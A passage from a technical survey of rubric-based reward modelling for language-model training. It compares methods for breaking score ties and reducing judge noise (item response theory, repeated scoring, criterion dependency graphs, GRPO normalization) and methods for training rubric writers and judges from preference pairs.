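For example, suppose we score notices A and B on only the two criteria where they differ. Advice on storing water has difficulty 0, naming a contact has difficulty 1, and both discriminations and the assumed variance are 1. Notice B, which passes the harder criterion, gets a quality of about 0.30, and A gets about 0.25. If the difficulties were −1 and 0 instead, A would rank higher, at −0.25 against B's −0.30, because B's failure on a very easy criterion would count most.

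Yazdani and colleagues applied both curves to the same verdicts, with every discrimination set to 1. Among pairs with equal pass counts, the Gaussian curve separated 83.3% on their Medical dataset and 39.3% on Science, while the logistic curve separated none. The pairs still tied under the Gaussian curve presumably had identical verdicts. These percentages measure how many ties the method broke, not how often the better response scored higher. Which response scores higher also depends on using the Gaussian curve, which the data only slightly favor. The full model's average AUROC in fitting the judge's verdicts was 87.1% with the Gaussian curve and 86.3% with the logistic one.

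Rubric weights already break some of these ties. In groups of eight responses, switching from weighted points to the full method reduced the share of tied pairs from 5.8% to 3.6% on Medical and from 20.6% to 19.1% on Science.

Training a 4-billion-parameter Qwen policy on the inferred quality raised the average share of criteria met by 1.7 percentage points compared with ordinary GRPO. Each condition had only one training run, so chance differences between runs could explain much of this gain. With two other policies, the differences were −0.2 and +0.1 points.

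The method can also reduce the number of judge calls. How much a verdict is expected to reveal about quality is

$$I_j(z) = a_j^2\,\frac{\phi(u_j)^2}{P_j(1-P_j)}, \qquad u_j = a_j(z-b_j),$$

where $\phi$ is the normal density. This is greatest when a response has a 50% chance of passing, and about half as large at 90%. Yazdani and colleagues judge the most informative criteria first and update the estimated qualities after each one. With half of the criteria judged, the trained policy's average score was within 0.1 points of ordinary GRPO with all of them. On Medical and Science, each training step took 24–29% less time than with full judging.

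A drawback of using item response theory with rubrics is that it ignores the weights someone chose. A missing date would lower the tenant notice's score more than an impolite tone would only if the date criterion revealed more about general quality. The model also assumes that a single quality lies behind every criterion, which is doubtful for a rubric that rewards both brevity and thoroughness, because improving one often harms the other.

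### Scoring several times

Scoring each response several times and adding the scores makes ties rarer, because scores vary from run to run. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes DeepSeek-GRM, a judge trained to write its own principles for each request and then rate every response from 1 to 10. Adding the ratings from $k$ runs gives a total from $k$ to $10k$, so eight runs allow 73 possible totals instead of 10. Each run can also produce different principles, so the total can reflect more than one view of what matters.

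They also trained a second model to recognize runs likely to rank the best response first, and added up only the half it rated highest. The table shows average scores on several reward model benchmarks.

| Judge | 1 run | 8 runs | 32 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted judge | 67.0 | 67.6 | – |
| DeepSeek-GRM | 67.9 | 70.6 | 71.0 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, better half of runs | – | 72.0 | 72.8 |

Most of the gain comes from the first eight runs, and quadrupling the number to 32 adds less than a point. The prompted judge improved by only 0.6 points with eight runs, or 1.1 when the researchers also used its token probabilities, so repetition alone doesn't guarantee a large gain. Liu and colleagues broke ties at random in these tests, so the gains can't come merely from having fewer ties.

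DeepSeek-GRM rates all the responses in one prompt, so its ratings are not pointwise in the sense used here. ReVeR tests a judge that is given one response at a time. Averaging five scores per response raised the first version's average accuracy from 68.1% to 73.5%, above the 71.7% that the larger model it learned from reached with a single score. Because ReVeR counts ties as errors, part of this gain could come from breaking ties at random. On the chat part of RubricBench, accuracy rose by 2.4 points, and randomly picking a winner in the 3.5% of pairs that originally tied would have added about 1.8 points.

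### Criteria that depend on one another

Rubric scoring usually gives credit for each criterion separately, even when one makes sense only if another is met. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, represent these dependencies as a graph. Suppose one criterion requires the correct duration of the water shutoff and another requires advice on how much water to store for that period. One notice gives the wrong duration and sensible advice based on it, while another gives the right duration and no advice. The two notices tie if the criteria have equal weights, even though advice based on the wrong duration is of little use.

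Their method, GEAR, has a language model mark such dependencies once for each rubric. It then discounts a criterion when its prerequisites are doubtful:

$$\hat q_i = p_i \prod_{j} \big(\hat q_j + (1-\hat q_j)\lambda_{ji}\big).$$

Here $p_i$ is the judge's score for criterion $i$ between 0 and 1, $\hat q_i$ is the discounted score, and the product runs over the criteria on which $i$ depends. The constant $\lambda_{ji}$ is the share of credit that remains if prerequisite $j$ fails. It is 0.6 for a weak prerequisite, 0.2 for a strong one, and 0 when criterion $i$ applies only if $j$ is met. For example, a penalty for leaving out a medical caution should apply only if the response gives medical advice.

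If the duration is a strong prerequisite, the notice with the wrong duration gets only 0.2 points for its advice, while the other gets 1 point for the right duration. The notice with the right duration now scores higher, which is sensible. The discount shrinks as the prerequisite's score rises, so a less certain judgment of 0.3 would reduce the dependent criterion to 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.44 of its original value.

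Lv and colleagues trained two policies, each with a different way of adding up the criteria, and tested them on medical, writing and legal benchmarks. Each figure is an average over the three benchmarks and three runs.

| Aggregation | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 66.4 | 66.6 |
| No credit if a prerequisite fails | 64.0 | 64.1 |
| GEAR | 72.6 | 73.9 |

Removing all credit when a prerequisite failed did worse than ignoring dependencies, probably because one wrong verdict on a prerequisite then cancels correct verdicts on everything that depends on it. GEAR also improved the explicit scoring method from *Rubrics as Rewards*, by 5.5 points with the Qwen policy and 6.0 with Llama. These gains measure the value of assigning credit more sensibly, and breaking ties is only a by-product. GEAR needs the language model to identify dependencies correctly, because a mistaken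 link would discount credit that a response had earned.

### Choosing between the methods

The table compares the methods to probability-based scoring. The last column matters most for a strong policy, whose responses often pass exactly the same criteria.

| Method | Judging cost compared with pass/fail | Data needed | Token probabilities needed? | Can separate identical pass/fail verdicts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
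| Probability-based scoring | About the same | None | Yes | Yes |
| Graded verdicts | About the same | None | No | Yes |
| Hard rules first, graded principles | About the same, plus any programs | None for the formula; ReVeR's models learned from about 30,000 preference pairs | No | Yes |
| Item response theory | The same, or about half with selected criteria | Pass/fail verdicts on earlier responses | No | No |
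| Repeated scoring | Multiplied by the number of runs | None for a simple sum; labeled responses to train a model that selects runs | No | Yes, if results vary between runs |
| Dependency graph | The same, plus one graph per rubric | None | No | Only if the judge gives graded scores or probabilities |

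## Training the rubric writer and the judge from preference pairs

All of these methods depend on how good the rubric is and how well the judge applies it. Developers can train both the rubric writer and the judge, but their training data is mostly preference pairs, which don't include the scores or verdicts that a pointwise judge has to produce.

Reinforcement learning can train the judge from preference pairs without target scores. The judge scores the two responses separately, and a program checks whether the preferred one scored higher. Training reinforces the judge's attempts that pass this check. Jiang and colleagues train both the rubric writer and the judge this way in Rubric-ARROW, using the probability margin as the score on each criterion.

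### Warm-up

Jiang and colleagues start with two copies of Qwen-3-8B, one to write rubrics from the request alone and one to judge responses. They first train both to imitate examples, using rubrics from the OpenRubrics dataset and GPT-5-mini's verdicts on each response. They keep a preference pair only if those verdicts give the preferred response the higher total, which removes ties as well as wrong orderings.

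After the warm-up, Jiang and colleagues train only on preference pairs, with no more verdicts from a larger model. They train the judge and the rubric writer in turn, keeping one fixed while the other learns. They do this three times, each time on a new part of the data.

### The judge's reward

In the judge phase, the judge scores each response $n$ times against a rubric written in advance. Its output is partly random, so the scores vary. Let $s^+_m$ be the $m$-th score of the preferred response, $s^-_m$ the $m$-th score of the rejected one, and $\bar s^+$ and $\bar s^-$ the two averages. The rewards are

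$$R^+_m = \mathbf{1}\left[s^+_m > \bar s^-\right], \qquad R^-_m = \mathbf{1}\left[s^-_m < \bar s^+\right],$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if not. Each score is compared with the average for the other response.

Suppose the landlord prefers notice B, and the judge scores it 0.85, 0.80 and 0.60, for an average of 0.75. It scores notice A 0.62, 0.70 and 0.78, for an average of 0.70. Each score for B earns a reward if it is above A's average, and each score for A earns one if it is below B's average. The first two scores for each notice therefore earn a reward, and the third does not. GRPO, which here trains the judge, puts all six rewards in one group. The four rewarded scores get an advantage of +0.71, and the other two get −1.41.

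The reward depends only on the order of the scores, so adding 0.1 to all six would not change it. Like Bradley-Terry training, this training does not determine the overall level of the scores.

Training the judge with GRPO may also make its probabilities less useful for breaking ties. GRPO makes every token in a successful evaluation more likely, including the verdicts. Over many updates, this could push the verdict probabilities toward 0 and 1, where they carry less information. Jiang and colleagues don't report how the probabilities changed during training.

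### When the reward points the right way

Jiang and colleagues prove two results about this reward. In both, they model a score as the response's average score plus random noise. Let $\Delta$ be the preferred response's average score minus the rejected one's, and let $J_n$ be the expected reward when the judge scores each response $n$ times.

The first theorem is about preference consistency. If the noise is independent, continuous, symmetric and zero on average, then $J_n$ is above one half exactly when $\Delta$ is positive. This is because the difference between a score and the opposite average equals $\Delta$ plus symmetric noise. The noise alone would make the difference positive half the time, and a positive $\Delta$ raises that share above half. A judge's expected reward on a pair is therefore more than half of the maximum only if its average scores put the pair in the right order.

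Pass/fail verdicts violate the assumption of continuous scores. Suppose the rejected notice always scores 8/9 under hard aggregation, while the preferred one scores 8/9 in 80% of runs and 1 in the other 20%. The preferred notice has the higher average, so $J_n$ should be above one half. But with six scores per notice, each of the preferred notice's scores is rewarded only 20% of the time. Each of the rejected notice's scores is rewarded if at least one of the preferred notice's six scores is 1, which happens 74% of the time. The expected reward is the average of these two rates, 47%.

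If both notices always score 8/9, every reward is 0. A tied pair gives the judge no more reward than a reversed one and provides no training signal for GRPO. Probability margins rarely tie exactly, so they fit the theorem better. The fit is still imperfect because a margin can't exceed 1. When a judge assigns a pass a probability near 1, its errors mostly lower the score, so the noise isn't symmetric.

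The second theorem explains the use of averages. If the noise is normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$ for both responses, the difference between one score and the opposite average has variance $\sigma^2 + \sigma^2/n$, so

$$J_n = \Phi\left(\frac{\Delta}{\sigma\sqrt{1+1/n}}\right).$$

If the quality gap $\Delta$ equals the noise $\sigma$, the reward is correct 76% of the time with one score per response, 79% with two and 82% with six. This accuracy can't exceed 84% however many scores the judge gives, because each reward still depends on one noisy score. Averaging the scores requires no extra evaluations, since GRPO already uses several.

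Jiang and colleagues also prove that, under standard assumptions about the training algorithm, each phase approaches a point where small changes to the model being trained no longer help. This result assumes the other model stays fixed, so it doesn't guarantee that alternating between the phases converges.

### The rubric writer's reward

In the other phase, the judge stays fixed and the rubric writer produces several rubrics for each request. The judge scores both responses with each rubric, and a rubric succeeds if the preferred response scores higher. In simplified form, its reward is

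$$R = \mathbf{1}\left[s^+ > s^-\right] - \lambda\,\Omega,$$

where $\Omega$ measures unnecessary length or repetition and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. In practice, Jiang and colleagues used a bonus for short rubrics instead:

$$R = \begin{cases} 1.1 & \text{if the rubric succeeds, is the shortest that does, and } \bar K \ge 5,\\ 1 & \text{if it succeeds otherwise,}\\ -1 & \text{if it fails.}\end{cases}$$

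Here $\bar K$ is the average number of criteria in the successful rubrics for that request. A tie counts as a failure, as in *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*.

The effect of the small bonus depends on how many rubrics in the group succeed. Suppose four of six succeed, with 5, 6, 7 and 8 criteria. The shortest gets an advantage of about +0.79 and the other three +0.68, so length hardly matters. If all six succeed and one is the shortest, that one gets +2.24 and the other five −0.45. GRPO then discourages five rubrics that worked, only because they were longer. The condition on $\bar K$ is meant to prevent the rubrics from becoming too short, but it applies to the average, so a rubric with three criteria can still earn the bonus if the others are long enough.

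Removing the bonus lowered average accuracy on ten tests from 73.1% to 72.3%. Accuracy fell on seven of the tests and rose on three, including the instruction-following tests IFBench and FollowBench.

### What the training added

The table shows average accuracy on the same ten tests. With five votes, each system judges every pair five times and the majority decides. Rubric-RM is the pairwise judge trained on OpenRubrics, and RIFL is a judge trained with the method from *AdvancedIF*.

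| System | One run | Five votes |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B, prompted, pointwise | 57.3 | – |
| Rubric-ARROW, warm-up only | 69.3 | 72.0 |
| Rubric-ARROW | 73.1 | 75.6 |
| Rubric-RM | 70.1 | 73.0 |
| RIFL | 71.7 | 72.5 |

The warm-up scored 12 points above the prompted model, and reinforcement learning added another 3.8. Some of the 12 points may come from fewer ties rather than better judgment. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy by 8.2 points on the harder chat pairs in RewardBench but by only 0.4 on FollowBench. Jiang and colleagues describe Rubric-RM as the strongest rubric-based competitor, but RIFL scores higher in their own results. In single runs, their model leads Rubric-RM by 3.0 points and RIFL by 1.4.

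They then used the scores to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as a policy. IFEval measures how often the policy follows instructions that a program can check. In Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval, a language model compares the policy's answers with another model's.

| Source of the training signal | DPO: IFEval | DPO: Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval | GRPO: IFEval and AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original policy) | 77.3 | 41.0 | 56.1 |
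| Skywork reward model | 76.0 | 47.9 | 63.0 |
| RIFL | 79.4 | 47.5 | 61.9 |
| Rubric-ARROW, warm-up only | 78.0 | 47.4 | 63.6 |
| Rubric-ARROW | 80.7 | 50.7 | 65.4 |

A second round of DPO raised the Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval average to 53.0 but slightly lowered IFEval, to 80.3. With GRPO, the warm-up scorer accounts for 7.5 of the 9.3 points gained. On AlpacaEval, the policy trained with the fully trained scorer beats the one trained with the warm-up scorer only after a correction for answer length, by 49.3 to 44.9. Without the correction, it scores slightly lower, at 50.9 against 51.4. It therefore seems to rely less on long answers to win comparisons.

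None of these results shows how much the probability margins contributed to the 3.8 points. Jiang and colleagues report no run in which they trained the judge with pass/fail totals. Their tie experiment used a judge trained with margins and changed the scoring rule only after training. To isolate the effect, they would have to train two judges on the same pairs, one with each scoring rule, and test both judges with both rules.

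### The pairwise predecessor

Rubric-ARROW adapts Rubric-ARM, an earlier pairwise method from *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026). Rubric-ARM trains a rubric writer and a judge that sees both responses. The judge receives a reward of 1 for choosing the labeled response, plus a reward for addressing every criterion in the required format. The rubric writer receives 1 if the judge chooses correctly with its rubric. The judge's choice can be compared directly with the label because both pick one of the two responses.

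Rubric-ARM averaged 74.8% on the same ten tests, or 76.2% with five votes, compared with 73.1% and 75.6% for Rubric-ARROW. Both use Qwen-3-8B and preference pairs from OpenRubrics. Jiang and colleagues leave Rubric-ARM out of their comparison. The gap between the two methods is only a rough estimate of the accuracy lost to pointwise scoring, because they also differ in their warm-up and rewards.

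Rubric-ARM and Rubric-ARROW are about equal as training signals. DPO with Rubric-ARM gave 80.4 on IFEval and 51.7 on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval. Rubric-ARM's GRPO results average 65.7, calculated the same way as Rubric-ARROW's 65.4.

Xu and colleagues use a pairwise judge with GRPO by comparing each sampled response with one reference response, which the policy writes with randomness turned off. The judge compares them in both orders, and the reward is the share of the two comparisons that the sampled response wins. This takes two judge calls per response, while a pointwise judge that marks the whole rubric at once needs one. The reward can only be 0, 0.5 or 1, so any group of four or more responses must contain a tie. Pairwise judging used this way therefore doesn't prevent ties.

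Xu and colleagues also explain why they train the judge before the rubric writer. Let $p(r)$ be the chance that the judge chooses correctly with rubric $r$, and let $u(r)$ be the change to the rubric writer that makes $r$ more likely. The variance of the rubric writer's update is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[p(r)(1-p(r))\,\lVert u(r)\rVert^2\right] + \text{Var}_r\big(p(r)\,u(r)\big).$$

The first term comes from the judge's unreliability, and the second from differences between rubrics. When the judge learns from a fixed rubric, there is no second term. Xu and colleagues prove that the judge's updates are less noisy overall if the rubric writer's gradients are large enough relative to the judge's.

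Training the rubric writer before the judge lowered average accuracy from 74.8% to 72.4%. Almost three quarters of that drop comes from one test of precise instruction following, where accuracy fell from 41.9% to 24.4%. Training the rubric writer first gave higher accuracy on four of the ten tests.

### Rewarding the order or the gap

Three other methods turn pairs into pointwise supervision. *IRPM* trains a judge to write a critique and then a score from 0 to 10, based on six fixed qualities such as relevance and accuracy. *PaTaRM* (Jian, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) gives the judge fixed criteria for each type of task and has it add one to three more for each response. Hu and colleagues have their judge, CE-RM-4B, write criteria from the request alone, then score each response.

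| Method | Source of the criteria | An evaluation of the preferred response earns a reward if |
|---|---|---|
| Rubric-ARROW | Request | Its score is above the rejected response's average |
| *IRPM* | Fixed list | Its score is above the rejected response's average, by a margin if the preference is strong |
| PaTaRM | Fixed list, plus criteria written for each response | Its score is above the rejected response's average, with a larger reward for a wide gap |
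| CE-RM-4B | Request | Its score is above any of the rejected response's scores, with a reward equal to the share it beats |

*IRPM* also tests whether the reward should depend on how far apart the scores are. One variant gives each score of the preferred response the reward

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G}\sigma\left(s^+ - s^-_j\right),$$

the average Bradley-Terry probability that it beats the rejected response's $G$ scores. This follows most directly from the theory of preferences, but it was the only one of five variants that made training collapse. The judge could always earn slightly more by pushing the two responses' scores further apart, and GRPO's normalization amplified those gains. Comparing each score with the opposite average worked best.

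Jian and colleagues found almost the opposite. They compared two ways of rewarding a judge when its score for one response in a pair fell on the correct side of the other response's average score. One gave a constant reward of 1.3, and the other gave 1.2 for a gap of up to 2 points and 1.4 for a larger gap. With the constant reward, their 8-billion-parameter judge collapsed late in training, and the gap between its scores for preferred and rejected responses shrank. With the graded reward, the judge remained stable. They suggest that the constant reward let the judge exploit shortcuts because it gave small and large gaps the same reward.

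The two results may be compatible. When all of the judge's scores for a response are on the right side, the constant reward is the same for each, so GRPO gets no further training signal from that response. The graded reward still rises with the gap, but only up to 2 points, whereas *IRPM*'s probability keeps rising. A limited incentive for separation could therefore be safer than no incentive or an unlimited one. But *IRPM*'s best variant gives no extra reward for a wider gap and remained stable, so other differences between the methods must matter too.

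When the data record how strong each preference is, *IRPM* uses this to set the required score gap. A "better" response needs only a higher score, while a "much better" one must lead by a full point. It leaves out weaker preferences. On two benchmarks, an 8-billion-parameter judge averaged 70.7% when trained on all the pairs, 72.9% without the weaker preferences, and 74.0% when the required gaps were also added.

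Its results also fit Jiang and colleagues' variance theorem, which predicts that most of the benefit of additional scores comes from the first few. Raising the number of scores per response from two to four increased the average from 71.6% to 74.0%, and raising it to eight gave 73.7%.

### Shared criteria

PaTaRM's judge reads a response before adding criteria, so it can score two responses to the same request on different criteria. In one of Jian and colleagues' examples, a user asks for an easy way to clean a showerhead. The judge adds criteria on simplicity and safety for the better response. For the worse one, it adds those two plus comprehensiveness, on which the response gets 4 out of 10.

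Hu and colleagues tested whether this matters by prompting Qwen3-Max in three ways. On RM-Bench, which has six responses per request, it scored 79.8% without explicit criteria, 81.5% with criteria written for each response, and 83.0% with one set of criteria per request. On RewardBench, which has two responses per request, the scores were 90.0%, 90.3% and 90.6% in the same order. Shared criteria helped more when there were more responses to compare, as there are in a GRPO group.

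CE-RM-4B is a single model that learns to write criteria and apply them at the same time, from about 5,700 pairs. For each request it writes four sets of criteria, then uses each set to evaluate both responses twice. The reward for a set of criteria is the share of comparisons that the preferred response wins:

$$R_{\text{criteria}} = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\left[s^+_j > s^-_k\right].$$

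If the preferred response scores 8 and 7 and the rejected one 7 and 6.5, the preferred response wins three of the four comparisons. The fourth is a tie, which counts as zero, so the reward is 0.75. Rubric-ARROW would base the reward on a single comparison, so the rubric would get either full credit or none.

Hu and colleagues also measured how much training the rubric writer and training the judge each contribute. After imitating examples from Qwen3-Max, the model averaged 76.5% on three benchmarks. Using the fully trained model as the judge, but with rubrics from the earlier version, raised the average to 80.0%. Using the fully trained model to write the rubrics as well raised it to 81.1%. Better judging therefore accounts for about three quarters of the improvement. Jiang and colleagues don't separate the two effects in Rubric-ARROW, so the value of training its rubric writer is less clear.

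The gains in judging also improved policy training. Hu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B using GRPO with groups of eight and tested it on Arena-Hard. Its score rose from 66.5 to 77.6 with CE-RM-4B as the judge, and to 72.1 with a similar judge that wrote separate criteria for each response.

### Compared with Bradley-Terry training

Jian and colleagues trained PaTaRM and an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model on the same data, starting from the same 8-billion-parameter model. The Bradley-Terry model did better on RewardBench, scoring 86.3% to PaTaRM's 84.3%. On RM-Bench, which tests whether a scorer notices small errors and ignores style, PaTaRM scored 78.7% and the Bradley-Terry model scored 70.3%, slightly below the original model's 71.0%. *IRPM* reports a similar advantage over Bradley-Terry on JudgeBench, where its 32-billion-parameter judge scored 74.6% and a Bradley-Terry model trained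 on the same data scored 68.9%.

Jian and colleagues also tested how well the methods tolerate wrong labels by reversing some at random. With half of the labels reversed, the Bradley-Terry model and an ordinary pairwise judge both fell to about 50% accuracy, while PaTaRM's accuracy dropped and then recovered. PaTaRM can't have learned the correct preferences from these labels, because labels reversed half the time contain no information about which response is better. Jian and colleagues suggest that it kept some of the ability it had gained in the warm-up. The result is evidence that bad labels damage PaTaRM less than the other two methods.

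### Ties and score levels after training

Training doesn't eliminate ties when the judge writes its score as a number. *IRPM* allows decimals, yet its largest judge still tied on 8.2% of pairs. Averaging two scores per response reduced ties to 2.3% and raised average accuracy from 77.2% to 79.6%. Averaging eight reduced ties to 0.47% and raised accuracy to 81.3%. Ties received half credit, so breaking them at random would not have produced this gain.

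CE-RM-4B improved from 77.4% to 80.2% when Hu and colleagues averaged four scores. They report the clearest gains on benchmarks that don't handle ties explicitly, so some of the improvement may come from fewer ties.

Order-based rewards also allow the level of the scores to drift. During PaTaRM's training, the 8-billion-parameter judge's average score fell from 7.77 to 6.66 for preferred responses and from 4.54 to 2.04 for rejected ones. The gap widened from 3.2 to 4.6 points, as the reward encourages, but even the preferred responses lost more than a point. Hu and colleagues suggest anchoring the scale by adding a small number of responses with reliable absolute scores to the training data.

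## Using the score to select responses and train a model

In best-of-N sampling, a tie matters only if it is for first place. If five notices score 0.89, 0.89, 0.67, 0.67 and 0.33, the user sees one of the first two, and the tie at 0.67 has no effect.

Sampling more responses makes ties for first place more common. With five equally weighted criteria and a pass rate of 0.8 on each, 33% of responses get full marks. The chance that at least two do is 40% in a sample of four and 98% in a sample of sixteen. If the responses with full marks are the best third and the scorer orders all the others correctly, going from four samples to sixteen raises the selected response from the 78th percentile of quality to the 84th, on average. Sampling more than sixteen gains almost nothing, because the 84th percentile is the average of the best third. A scorer that ordered every response correctly, with no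 ties, would raise the selected response from the 80th percentile to the 94th over the same increase in samples.

A DPO pair built from the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring responses is less sensitive to ties. If several responses share the top score, any of them still scored higher than the lowest one, so the label is right. However, the policy may learn from a good response when a better one was available. Similarly, if several responses tie at the bottom, the rejected one may not be the worst. If all the responses tie, the developer can skip the request.

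### Errors among the best responses

Reinforcement learning also depends most on the top of the ranking. In the exact solution from which DPO is derived, training multiplies each response's probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is its score and a smaller $\beta$ lets the policy move further from the original model. Tied responses get the same factor, so their relative probabilities don't change. If the best third of responses tie for first place, even unlimited training can't raise average quality above the 84th percentile.

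Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, study wrong rankings using the same solution. They measure quality as a percentile among the original policy's responses and assume that the scorer may misorder responses but never ties them. Let $q(u)$ be the true quality of the response that the scorer places at percentile $u$. The trained policy's average quality is

$$\frac{\int_0^1 q(u)\,e^{u/\beta}\,du}{\int_0^1 e^{u/\beta}\,du}.$$

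With $\beta = 0.1$, the scorer's top-ranked response has about 148 times the weight of one ranked in the middle. The table applies the formula to a correct ranking and to rankings with one half reversed. The original policy's average is 0.50.

| $\beta$ | Correct ranking | Bottom half reversed | Top half reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| 0.2 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
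| 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.52 |

Scoring errors in the bottom half of responses soon stop affecting quality. With errors in the top half, quality rises at first and then falls as the policy drifts further, a pattern researchers call reward over-optimization. Zhang and colleagues also find that a scorer that ranks only the best 10% of responses correctly can come close to the optimum at moderate drift.

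The researchers then tried to write rubrics that separate strong responses. GPT-4.1 wrote a first rubric from the request, looked at two candidate responses, and added criteria to distinguish them. In one medical example, two strong responses tied until GPT-4.1 added a criterion requiring urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis. In the iterative version of the method, GPT-4.1 repeated this step, each time comparing the two responses that scored highest under the current rubric.

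The table shows results for Qwen3-8B-Base after GRPO training on each kind of rubric. The "good" responses came from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the "great" ones from Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the "diverse" ones from several strong models. The win rates are against Qwen3-8B, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. The last column shows how often the rubric picked the better of two strong responses, with ties counted as errors.

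| Rubric | General win rate | Medical win rate | HealthBench | Accuracy on strong pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request only | 31.3% | 21.7% | 0.300 | 40.3% |
| One good pair | 33.5% | 22.4% | 0.291 | 42.2% |
| One great pair | 36.8% | 26.5% | 0.316 | 45.8% |
| Four great pairs | 38.7% | 31.4% | 0.335 | 49.2% |
| Four great and diverse pairs | 39.7% | 34.4% | 0.351 | 47.9% |

Training on the better rubrics also delayed over-optimization. GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the win rates, which could favor the method, but scores also rose on HealthBench, which uses criteria written by physicians. Accuracy on strong pairs can't fully explain how good the policy is, since the diverse pairs gave the best policy but slightly lower accuracy. Imitating Gemini 2.5 Pro's responses gave a general win rate of 35.9%, higher than training on the first rubrics.

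### Small gaps and full-strength updates

Because GRPO divides each score's deviation from the group mean by the group's standard deviation, breaking a harmless tie can produce a full-strength update. For example, the scores 0.901, 0.902, 0.900 and 0.903 give advantages of −0.45, 0.45, −1.34 and 1.34. The scores 0.1, 0.2, 0 and 0.3 give the same advantages, although their gaps are a hundred times as large.

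*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) models a score as true quality plus random noise. Suppose true quality within a group has a standard deviation of 0.01 and the judge's noise has a standard deviation of 0.05. Noise then accounts for 96% of the variance in the scores, and GRPO still scales the differences between scores up to the usual size.

*Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) asks how often such an update points the right way. In a group of $G$ responses, independent noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ gives a response's gap from the group mean an error with variance $\sigma^2(1-1/G)$. If the noise is normal, a response whose true quality is $d$ above the mean gets a positive advantage with probability

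$$\Phi\left(\frac{d}{\sigma\sqrt{1-1/G}}\right).$$

With eight responses and $\sigma = 0.05$, this is 58% when $d = 0.01$ and almost 100% when $d = 0.2$. GRPO's updates are about the same size for both kinds of group.

Random errors partly cancel over many requests, although they make training less stable, while systematic errors add up. If a judge is always slightly more confident about notices that begin with "Important", then whenever the responses would otherwise tie, GRPO will push the policy toward that word as strongly as it would for a large difference in score.

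When every score is 0 or 1, dividing by the group's standard deviation has a limited effect on the relative size of updates. In a group of eight with at least one of each score, the standard deviation is between 0.33 and 0.5, so the division changes the relative size by a factor of at most 1.51. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) derives this limit and contrasts it with fractional rewards. Li and colleagues trained models to recommend titles to Reddit users. One of their rewards was the share of repliers who had suggested a title. With this reward, if only one list in a group includes a suggested title, that list can get the same advantage whether one of 40 repliers suggested the title or all 40 did. One training run with this reward diverged after about 850 steps. A run with a different model and a control on list length was stable, so Li and colleagues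 describe the amplification as a worst case.

### Limiting the effect of noise

The simplest remedy is to omit the division, as Dr. GRPO does. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality*, omitting it raised a Llama model's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval from 48.7% to 52.6%. It also raised the win rate by 3.5 and 5.3 points in two versions of the training that rewarded diversity as well. The scores used in training came from a Bradley-Terry reward model, not a rubric. On mathematics problems with exact 0/1 rewards, the division made little difference.

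*AlphaBet* (2026) reports a similar result for forecasting. A model trained with the Brier score or a logarithmic score gave worse probabilities when GRPO divided by the standard deviation, mainly because its forecasts became too extreme. Its accuracy in picking the most likely outcome stayed about the same.

Dividing by each group's standard deviation can also help. With a 2-billion-parameter model, Li and colleagues got better results this way than by dividing by the whole batch's standard deviation, even with fractional rewards. Their rewards came from counting people's suggestions, not from a noisy judge, so small gaps between rewards were more trustworthy than they would be in rubric scoring.

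Another remedy is to ignore gaps below a minimum size. *QUEST*'s five reward levels and TrustJudge's tolerance both do this, although it is unclear how much either improves training. A developer could choose the minimum by scoring some responses twice to estimate the noise. If the noise in each score has a standard deviation of 0.05, two equally good responses will differ by more than 0.14 only about 5% of the time. Rounding to fixed levels can still separate nearly identical scores. Under *QUEST*'s rule, for example, 0.4249 becomes 0 and 0.4251 becomes 0.25.

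A developer can also drop groups whose scores barely differ. In *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) initially dropped a group if the standard deviation of its scores was at most 0.03 or if at least 70% of its pairs tied. They adjusted these limits during training, aiming to drop about 20% of groups. The policy averaged 73.0 on eight benchmarks with this filter and 70.8 without it. Groups whose scores all tie already have zero advantage, so most of this benefit probably came from dropping near-ties.

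Averaging several scores for each response reduces the noise but multiplies the number of judge calls. *ODRPO* (Patel, Wang and Dhillon, 2026) measured this noise by having a 30-billion-parameter Qwen judge score eight responses to each of 1,000 prompts, from 1 to 10, in 16 rounds. The paper summarizes the judge's consistency with Kendall's W, which is 1 if every round ranks the responses identically and near 0 if the rankings are unrelated. The median W was 0.614, equivalent to an average rank correlation of about 0.59 between two rounds. Part of this disagreement may be reasonable, because responses from the same model can be nearly equal in quality.

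Patel and colleagues then trained policies using the judge's most common score from 1, 8, 16 or 32 runs. They trained with MaxRL, a relative of GRPO that divides by the group's mean score instead of its standard deviation. The win rate against the untrained policy was 53.2% with one score per response and peaked at 54.6% with 16, a small gain for 16 times as many judge calls. The most common score is a whole number, so this method also leaves more ties than averaging would.

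ODRPO splits a score from 1 to 10 into pass/fail questions, asking whether the score is at least 2, at least 3, and so on up to 10. It computes an advantage for each question and adds them up. Suppose four responses deserve 7, 8, 9 and 7, but the judge gives the last one a 1. In ordinary GRPO, this error increases the standard deviation and shrinks the difference in advantage between the first and third responses from 2.41 to 0.64. In ODRPO, the difference stays at 4.31 before weighting and rescaling, because the error affects only the questions from "at least 2" to "at least 7", which the first three responses all pass.

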